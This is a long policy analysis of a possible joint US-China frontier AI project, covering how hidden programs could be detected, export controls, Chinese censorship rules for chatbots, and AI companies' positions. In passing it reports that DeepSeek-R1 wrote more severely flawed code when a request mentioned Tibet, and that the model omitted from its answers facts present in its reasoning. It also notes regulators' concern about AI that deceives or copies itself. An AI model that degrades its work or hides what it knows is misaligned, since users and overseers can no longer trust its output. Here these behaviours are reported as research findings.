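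Research is harder to police than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models. The paper describes clusters of that size as "effectively undetectable". Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes far more chips, so a hidden program would be easiest to detect at that stage.

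Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance and ranks whistleblowers first for finding secret projects. He suggests paying them and offering asylum to their families. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. But AI systems may soon do much of the research, and they are easier to copy and hide than people.

A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, but not until 17 years after Moscow signed the convention banning such weapons. A hidden AI program might catch up with a joint project in one to four years, so inspectors would have to find it much faster. If they could reliably find every site with more than 10,000 chips, a single hidden site could have at most 1 percent of the compute of a million-chip project. It would need about two years to catch up if algorithms became nine times more efficient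 each year. A country that could hide 100,000 chips would need only about one year.

A treaty could instead allow each member a small, declared program that inspectors could visit. Members would then have some insurance without cheating, and inspectors can measure a known program far more easily than they can prove that none exists. A member could still hide a second program, but it would have less reason to take the risk.

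## National security objections to sharing

Security officials have reasons to oppose a joint project besides the risk that inspectors might miss a hidden AI program. The American case against sharing rests on four claims: frontier models are military assets, nobody can take back know-how after sharing it, Washington can't verify Chinese promises, and China already takes American technology without permission. American officials mostly make these claims when they argue about selling chips or slowing AI development, because there is no joint project for them to oppose. China has its own security objections, many of which mirror the American ones.

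### Military value

Two administrations have treated advanced AI as a military matter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that it wanted to impair China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons and AI. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and his former "AI czar", has described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions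 faster so that it can act before its adversaries do.

The US government doesn't withhold everything that has military uses. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began case-by-case review of applications to sell China the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip. BIS required exporters to certify that American buyers had enough of the chips, that the Chinese buyer had adequate security, and that an independent laboratory had tested the product (Federal Register, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

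By May, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 chips of this class to companies with Chinese ties. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Not every approval led to a sale, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Still, the approvals show that Washington will accept some military risk for commercial gain.

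Sharing a frontier model would be a much larger concession than selling chips. A buyer of chips still has to train a model on them, whereas an army could immediately use a model that can find flaws in software. Keeping military work out of the joint project wouldn't remove this objection, because the general model would have military uses.

### Know-how that nobody can take back

A government can keep some control over the chips it sells, but not over a training method that a foreign engineer has learned. American export law reflects this by treating telling a foreign national about a controlled technology as an export, even if the conversation takes place in the United States. A joint laboratory with Chinese staff would need broad permission for such conversations.

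Trump would let China buy advanced chips once they are out of date. During his November visit to Shenzhen, he told an interviewer that "in two years or three years" he would let Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* notes that his term ends in January 2029, so the decision could well fall to his successor. A year earlier, Bessent had called Blackwells the "crown jewel" and suggested selling them once Nvidia had several better products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*.

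Sharing models after a delay would not work. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so a two-year-old American model would be worse than the ones Chinese companies already give away. A model shared after two or three months would be useful to China, but the United States would lose much of its lead.

### Sacks's verification argument

In September 2026, as American AI executives were calling for slower development, Sacks told Fox News that China had already rejected the idea. He contrasted AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when Reagan's slogan for arms control was "trust, but verify". "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He concluded that a deal would "just hand the whole ball game to China".

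Sacks is right that current methods could miss a program large enough to matter. But the Cold War comparison supports him less than it seems to, because the United States and the Soviet Union also had no agreed way to check their 1974 limit on nuclear tests until they tried one out together in 1988. Nobody knows yet how far a similar effort would get with AI, because the two governments haven't made one.

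Sacks was arguing against a mutual slowdown, and his argument applies differently to a joint project. Partners in one laboratory can watch each other's staff at work, so they need fewer inspectors there. But undetected cheating would harm the United States more than it would under a slowdown, because a secret Chinese program could also draw on the joint research.

In May he said a dialogue was worthwhile and that the two countries might agree on cybersecurity standards, though Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* quotes him as expecting the results to be "a little bit limited". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, also thinks a formal agreement may be nearly impossible. She told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi only needed to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. That acknowledgement may be enough to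 start talks, but it wouldn't give either country a reason to open its laboratories to the other.

### Smuggling and copying

The US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, which Chinese companies can do through distillation. China replies that the US wants a monopoly.

The most prominent smuggling case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. It reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and American investigators are examining whether it diverted some to China. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence of this. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* reports that American intelligence suspects a former Megaspeed executive of spying for China, which China denies.

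Smuggling chips seems to matter less than renting computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get 7 percent of its advanced computing power from smuggled chips and nearly a third from data centers abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Most lawyers thought renting was legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller shipped nothing to the customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the agency now considers the practice to have been illegal since 2023. Some of what American officials call evasion therefore appeared to be legal under their own guidance.

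The smuggling and copying still weaken the case for a joint project. Even if Chinese companies act without orders, Beijing has been unable or unwilling to stop them, and a treaty would require it to police those same companies. A joint project would remove one motive for copying, since a country that has the model does not need to copy its answers. But it would bring Chinese staff inside an American laboratory, where the most valuable secrets are.

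### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, BIS issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in foreign data centers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's aim, which is to stop certain foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless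 the buyer is American.

| What a Chinese company might do | Before the rule | Since the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Buy Blackwell chips | Forbidden | Forbidden, though Trump suggests sales in two or three years |
| Buy H200 chips | Possible with a license | Possible with a license, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Rent chips in a data center abroad | Widely thought legal | Needs a license above about 750 H100s |

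A joint project would conflict with this policy. If it gave Chinese researchers access to 100,000 H100s in a third country, it would provide more than 130 times the limit. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the government could approve such a project, but it would then be licensing the access it has just restricted, on a huge scale.

The rule does loosen one control by abolishing a Biden-era restriction on exporting model weights, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This probably makes little difference, because the government never enforced the restriction, American companies keep their best weights secret anyway, and the government showed in June that it could cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models with a letter.

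The rule followed months of argument inside the administration. The Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative wanted to put Megaspeed on an export-control list, but the decision belonged to Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department. Trump authorized a crackdown on suspected chip diversion three times during the year and Lutnick repeatedly stalled it, according to an Axios account reported in Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*. Bessent complained about the delay on television on 13 November. When the rule came out three days later, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of the split.

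It is hard to tell how firm the policy is. In that interview, Bessent said Trump wanted China to get nothing better than an H100, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). But Commerce had been licensing the better H200 since January, after Trump himself announced the sales. A week after the interview, Bessent said the proper restrictions were in place. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that Trump had put off tougher limits before the summit, saying, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there."

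Chip controls are therefore partly negotiable. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding, already under strain before the rule, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. The two camps in Washington disagree about how many older chips to sell and how strictly to police them, but neither has proposed sharing frontier models. A victory for Lutnick's side would therefore not bring a joint project much closer.

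### China's security case

Chinese officials see American controls as the threat. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the November rule "economic coercion" and said the United States was suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. In a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, the commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and breaking the understanding between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures.

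China also worries about American pressure on its own chips. In May 2025 its commerce ministry protested against US guidance that it described as an attempt to ban advanced Chinese chips worldwide, including Huawei's Ascend line. Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports that the ministry accused Washington of using export controls to "restrain and suppress" China. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that relying on American chips is dangerous and that the United States will also obstruct the use of Chinese ones.

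The Chinese government has acted on this fear of dependence, even when doing so hurts its own companies. It told data center operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers, and in September 2025 its internet regulator barred some of the largest technology companies from buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to PC Gamer's *Trump says that nobody 'other than the United States' should have Nvidia's*. China also objects when the United States withholds chips, which is consistent with these restrictions if it wants American chips only until its own are good enough. A country with that goal would be reluctant to join a project that ran permanently on American hardware.

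The regulator also fears that American chips contain hidden means of access. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, another chip made for the Chinese market, and cited a proposal by American legislators to make exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied building in any back doors, and no public evidence shows that the H20 had one. The same suspicion would make a joint project harder to protect. Chips that shut down unless every partner renews its permission are one of the better safeguards against seizure, but Chinese engineers would have to satisfy themselves that an American-designed chip did not also have a second shutdown mechanism known only to the American government.

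China, like the United States, worries that its researchers will give away know-how. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or that American authorities would detain them as bargaining chips. The fear of detention had a precedent, since Canada had arrested a Huawei executive at the request of the United States in 2018. A joint laboratory would struggle to recruit if China's best researchers couldn't travel to it.

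China also suspects that American talk of AI safety is a way to hold it back. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower AI development, China's foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War playbook". ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) notes that Amodei did propose slowing China's progress and keeping the chip restrictions, but also said that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. So Beijing's suspicion has some basis. It also suits China, which would rather catch up than slow down, and it doesn't show that the dangers of AI are invented.

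China has the same verification problem. It can't inspect American laboratories, and the US government has permitted, restricted and delayed chip sales within a single year. Chinese officials could make the same argument about trust that Sacks made.

### Dissent in both capitals

Some people in both countries think the race itself is the security threat. Analysts warned in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the competition could drive humanity "off a cliff". Liao expects AI mistakes in war to keep costing lives until a catastrophe forces governments to reconsider. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. These views make security a reason against racing, because a lead doesn't protect anyone from a system its own makers can't control.

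China's establishment rarely airs its disagreements, so we can infer little about officials' private views from the lack of open dissent. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defense conference in Beijing in September that China and the United States should expand their dialogue on AI because there was "a growing need" for cooperation. His tone was far warmer than *Global Times*'s, but he was recommending talks rather than joint development.

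No serving official in either government appears to have publicly endorsed joint development of frontier AI. After Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi would "work together on reasonable regulations", which would leave each country building its own models. Gary Marcus, an American AI researcher and industry critic who holds no office, goes further in *An open letter to David Sacks*, urging Washington to at least consider working with China "towards AI for global good". Ansari, who fears the race more than most politicians do, wants to stop building these systems rather than share the work with China.

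## Chinese Communist Party control over what models say

If the two governments overcame their security objections, they would still have to agree on what a joint model may say about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. China requires chatbots to keep to the Communist Party's line and registers them before they reach the public. The United States has no such system, and many Americans would object to paying for censorship. Goldstein and Salib propose training one base model and adapting it into Chinese and American versions. That could work only if developers can add political limits late in a model's development.

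### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", which officially include democracy and freedom, but it also forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

Article 17 requires services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before release (Pan and Xu, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, 2026). By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study from the Slovak think tank CEIAS.

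The measures apply to services offered to the public in China. An early draft would have required a government review of every model, but the final version requires one only for public services, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. A joint laboratory could therefore train and test a model without filing it, and a company or ministry could probably use it internally. The duties would begin when somebody offered the Chinese public a chatbot or app built on the model. Newer rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, also concern products for the public. Chinese content law therefore has the least effect on military and scientific work, which is much of what governments want frontier AI for.

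*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has governed how AI services are assessed since November 2025. It lists 31 risks, eight of which are political or moral offenses against socialist values. The others include discrimination, copyright infringement and unreliable medical advice. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers that assessors sample must be free of all 31 risks. The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update every week.

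A company can't meet the standard by making its model avoid politics. The standard calls for 500 questions the model must refuse and another 500 it must answer, including some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. CEIAS reports that a model may wrongly refuse no more than 5 percent of harmless questions. A list of blocked words is therefore not enough, because the regulator also wants the model to give approved answers.

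From April to July 2025 the regulator ran an enforcement campaign. It reported that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. But the standard's American translators say it is unclear how far regulators can enforce its strictest parts while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

### How Chinese models answer

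Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 percent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

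The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so technical weakness can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 measures took effect. This suggests that regulation caused many of the refusals. Pan and Xu caution that their design can't prove this, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference.

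The US government tested three DeepSeek models in 2025 and found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The political test had 190 questions, according to the technology site iHLS. The absolute rates were low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. In a later test with more questions, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

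The CEIAS experiment tested for effects on subjects unrelated to China. In April 2026 its author asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 gave one sentence on Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Party's leadership. The table shows how often material about China displaced the country in question on the ten most sensitive topics.

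| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

These figures are rough because another AI model, Claude, scored the answers, each question was asked only once, and the requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them to various hosts that may add their own instructions. Still, the differences between the models suggest that Chinese companies can meet the same rules with very different amounts of distortion. Taiwan was the exception, with Qwen giving a politically scripted answer to nearly every question about it, including one about its food.

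### Where the limits enter

In pretraining, a model learns from trillions of words of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. The company that runs the service can then add filters that block certain questions or replies.

Some political slant comes from pretraining alone. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. The American companies that made these models didn't have to satisfy a Chinese regulator, so the slant most likely comes from the Chinese-language training text, which decades of censorship have shaped. A joint model trained on the Chinese internet would pick up some of this slant even if nobody wanted it to.

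But Pan and Xu found that refusals depended much less on the language of the question than on the model's country of origin. If slanted text were the whole explanation, Chinese models should have answered far more freely in English.

Fine-tuning probably accounts for much of the difference. CEIAS summarizes a study in which researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own computers, without the company's filters, and still found censorship. In other research, sensitive facts appeared in DeepSeek's intermediate reasoning but not in its final answer. The model had therefore learned the facts in pretraining, and later training apparently taught it to omit them. Filters also censor output, since Pan and Xu saw whole conversations shut down and deleted.

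This is fairly good news for Goldstein and Salib, because the two countries could share the most expensive stage and diverge afterwards. But it matters which way they diverge. *Guided Intelligence*, a report for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove what it calls the Party's guidance from the finished product.

A company called CTGT had more success by training a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions. The DeepSeek model's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, while the new model's answer was that the evidence showed the state had held them in "internment-type facilities". Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, notes that the study covers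 only one pair of models and doesn't explain why the censorship didn't carry over. CTGT sells customized models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

The two findings are compatible because CTGT copied a model's answers into a new system, while the Swedish report concerns developers who started from the Chinese model itself. A joint laboratory would also start from a shared base, so it would be safer to keep that base free of political fine-tuning and let China add its restrictions than to start from a restricted model and have American engineers remove them.

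### What two national versions would settle

Releasing separate Chinese and American versions of the model would settle most disputes about what a chatbot tells the public. The Chinese version could call Taiwan a province of China, the American version could describe the Tiananmen massacre, and neither government would have to endorse the other's answers.

The training data would be harder to divide. Under the Chinese standard, training data includes pretraining text, so a company offering the Chinese version would have to account for what went into the shared base. The company must reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter everything else. Assessors then check at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96 percent must pass.

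That pass mark leaves room for a large amount of forbidden material. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Four percent of that would be 600 billion tokens, more than enough for a model to learn about every subject the Party forbids. Regulators might well be stricter about politics than about copyright, but under the written rule a base model trained on broad data could pass. China could also exempt the joint project, or the partners could filter the shared data and restore the missing material in the American version.

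American partners would have trouble finding out exactly what the rules are. The Chinese government completed a separate standard on training data in April 2025, but the American translators of the draft (*Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*) had found no public copy of the final text. TC260's earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) required any service built on another company's foundation model to use one already on file with the authorities. If regulators applied that rule to the joint project, they would in effect have to approve the shared base model as well as the Chinese version.

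A highly autonomous system raises a more serious problem, because its values affect what it does as well as what it says. CEIAS cites research by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time. Adding a politically sensitive detail to the request, such as that the code was for use in Tibet, made severe flaws up to 50 percent more likely. The cause is unclear, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended it. But if political training can affect the code a model writes, the partners couldn't assume that safety test results for the shared base also applied to the two versions. They would have to test each version, and China might not want Americans examining how its version handles politics.

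The partners would also have to decide whom an autonomous system obeys, including whether it should report a user to the police or refuse to help track members of a minority. Werbach (2025) notes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that China has used AI to enforce its policies toward the Uyghurs. A separate Chinese version would keep such work out of the American product, but it would still build on American researchers' work.

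Publishing the weights would undo much of the separation between the Chinese and American versions. Chinese users could download the American version or strip the restrictions from their own, and developers elsewhere could build on the Chinese version and pass on its slant. Chinese companies already publish their weights, so Beijing tolerates some of this risk. But a joint project would still have to choose which version to offer other countries, and neither government would want the other's answers to become the default in Indonesia or Brazil.

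Someone would also have to write a specification for the shared base, the document that sets out how a model should behave. In the United States, companies write their own. The organizations that drafted China's standard included DeepSeek, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, several universities, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

TC260 told providers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological weapons, which are also standard concerns at American laboratories. Werbach suggests that China and the United States could cooperate on methods for assessing models, since both have done a lot of work on them. A specification that covered only these dangers and left politics to the national versions looks achievable.

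### Party control of the laboratory

The Party also seeks influence over companies. Chinese law requires companies to let Party members organize inside them. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of the three seats on its board. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 restricts sending important data abroad.

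A joint laboratory in Shanghai would probably have a Party committee, and the American partner would want to know whether the committee had a say in hiring or research. In 2017 German business representatives warned that firms might leave China if the Party kept pressing for influence over their joint ventures. Most stayed, which suggests that companies will tolerate a good deal of pressure from the Party for access to a large market. The US government would probably be less tolerant in a project that held military secrets.

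Putting the laboratory in a third country would reduce the Party's formal role, but Chinese staff would still have families in China and a legal duty to help its intelligence services. Making two national versions of the model would not change either fact.

### American content requirements

The American government also makes demands about what models say. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that must not distort answers. *America's AI Action Plan*, published the same day, directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which led to the DeepSeek test.

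China's rules are much broader than the American order, which governs only what the US government buys. A company that ignores the order can still sell the same model to everyone else. A Chinese company that can't satisfy the regulator can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the public. The First Amendment would make a general licensing system like China's very hard to defend in an American court.

The order would still matter to a joint project, because federal agencies would be among its main American users. A model that recited Party slogans when someone asked about Australia would presumably fail the neutrality test. Officials in Washington also disagree about what counts as neutral, so the American specification could change every four years with a new administration.

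### Would content sink a deal?

The Party's control over what models say could rule out a joint project. The Party believes that its hold on power depends on controlling information, so it would be reluctant to let a laboratory it only half controls build a system that hundreds of millions of Chinese people might use to learn about the world. In the United States, opponents could use a single screenshot of the Chinese version denying the detention camps in Xinjiang to ask why taxpayers had helped build it.

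Google's experience supports both this view and the opposite one. In 2006, the company launched a censored search engine in China while running an uncensored one elsewhere, and having separate versions worked well enough technically for four years. Distrust ended the arrangement in 2010, when Google stopped censoring after hackers broke into its systems and targeted the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Its plans for a new censored search engine leaked in 2018, and protests from employees and members of Congress led Google to drop the project.

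Those who think the two countries could negotiate over what models say can point out that the Chinese rules don't cover research or internal use, that much of the models' political behavior seems to arise after pretraining, and that neither government has cited content as its reason for refusing to pool AI work. When Trump rejected integrating AI work with China, he talked about the American lead.

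On this evidence, content looks more like something the partners could negotiate than a deal-breaker, at least for a project that keeps its weights secret and mainly serves governments, scientists and companies. It would become a deal-breaker if Beijing insisted on approving the shared base model, or if Washington insisted that the Chinese version answer freely about Tiananmen. Autonomous agents are the hardest case, because the partners would have to agree on what the system may do to people as well as what it may tell them.

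## What frontier AI companies want

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google own the models that a joint project would start from, so its chances depend partly on these companies. Their leaders often call for international cooperation, which could mean safety talks with China, a coordinated slowdown, a joint project among allies, or one that includes China. In a coordinated slowdown, companies would keep their separate models but develop them more slowly under common limits.

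A company loses almost nothing from talks. A slowdown delays its revenue, but it delays its competitors' revenue too. An allied project or pooling could take away its best models.

| Company | How close it has come to supporting a joint project | What its idea leaves out or open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A coalition of democracies that share chips | A common laboratory, and China |
| OpenAI | A project set up by governments, which it suggested in 2023 | Which countries would join |
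| Google DeepMind | An international research project like CERN | Who would own the models |
| xAI | Chinese laboratories taking part in reviews before release | Joint development |
| Meta | Publishing model weights | Shared control |
| Nvidia | Selling chips to China | Any sharing of models |

### Anthropic

Anthropic has explained its position in the most detail. Its May policy paper, *2028* (2026), argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centers to Chinese companies and curb distillation. Otherwise, Anthropic expects a close race in which companies in both countries test their models less and governments hesitate to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but says these work best while the United States has a large lead. It also warns that the United States will lose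 its advantage if it gives its technology directly to competitors, which pooling would require.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comes closer to an allied project. He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also use AI to defend each other, and other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. But each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The essay proposes no common laboratory, and a member such as Japan would have no vote on what Anthropic trains.

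In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress, partly because AI was starting to speed up its own development. The title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies published in late July. Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

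Anthropic committed to the first step immediately because it didn't need anyone else's consent. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He would instead make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait and delaying one large training run by six weeks.

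Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it kept up the 14-day wait. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These estimates come from a model with wide margins of error, but they suggest that Anthropic has so far given up very little speed.

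### OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed with Amodei about pacing. Shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington, he said that Trump and Xi would deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI. *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as hoping for "some shared standards and testing". The News International's *Altman* (2026) describes the idea as closer to a shared checklist than a sweeping treaty. Such a deal could make both countries' models safer, but each country would still build its own.

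Altman may have chosen the prize to appeal to Trump, who had just rejected a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reads the remark as an indirect reply to him.

OpenAI previously suggested something much closer to a joint project. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues wrote that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. They also wanted an international agency like the IAEA to inspect the most advanced efforts. They didn't say whether China would belong to the project or who would own its models.

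OpenAI's later statements were more competitive. In 2024 Altman called for a coalition led by the United States to keep AI democratic, and in 2025 the company told the White House that DeepSeek was under Chinese state control. *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Altman now sees two major risks, people losing control of AI and one person or company gaining too much power. The second risk is an argument for shared control, but the deal he wants from Trump and Xi wouldn't provide it.

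OpenAI's 2018 charter also promises that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. A joint project might qualify, but OpenAI would decide whether it did, and could easily cite Beijing's half of the control as a reason to refuse.

### Other American companies

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has supported a version of the CERN idea. In 2025 he said he would like an international collaboration to work on the final steps toward AGI, with a separate body to monitor unsafe projects. The collaboration could be an allied project or pooling, depending on its members. That year he also co-signed a Google statement that democracies should lead in AI development, which fits an allied project better than pooling. He also backed Amodei's September essay.

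Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has called for Chinese laboratories to join reviews of new models before their release. This would go further than exchanging test methods, because each country's experts would see something of the other's unreleased models. But the reviewers would have no say in how companies built those models.

Meta and Nvidia have different commercial interests. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 for publishing model weights, partly because he thought China could steal them anyway. He also wanted American companies to help their government and its allies keep an advantage. Nvidia makes money from chips no matter who trains the models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called export controls a failure. In May 2026 Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries had stalled by the time Trump left Beijing,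 according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Nvidia would benefit from more trade, which doesn't require a joint laboratory.

### Chinese developers

Chinese developers have a strong interest in American chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". A joint project could provide those chips, but ending export controls could also do so and would let the companies keep their models.

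Chinese AI companies also have ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said China should contribute original research instead of always following others, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made AGI the company's main goal in 2025. Both companies have published model weights, but Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models private. If that continues, the laboratories will have more to lose by sharing those models.

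Chinese and American companies have made a common promise of restraint once. In Seoul in May 2024, China's Zhipu joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a limit. But each company sets its own limit and judges whether its models have reached it. In September 2026, ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* described Zhipu and Moonshot as still "turning the crank" while American executives discussed slowing down.

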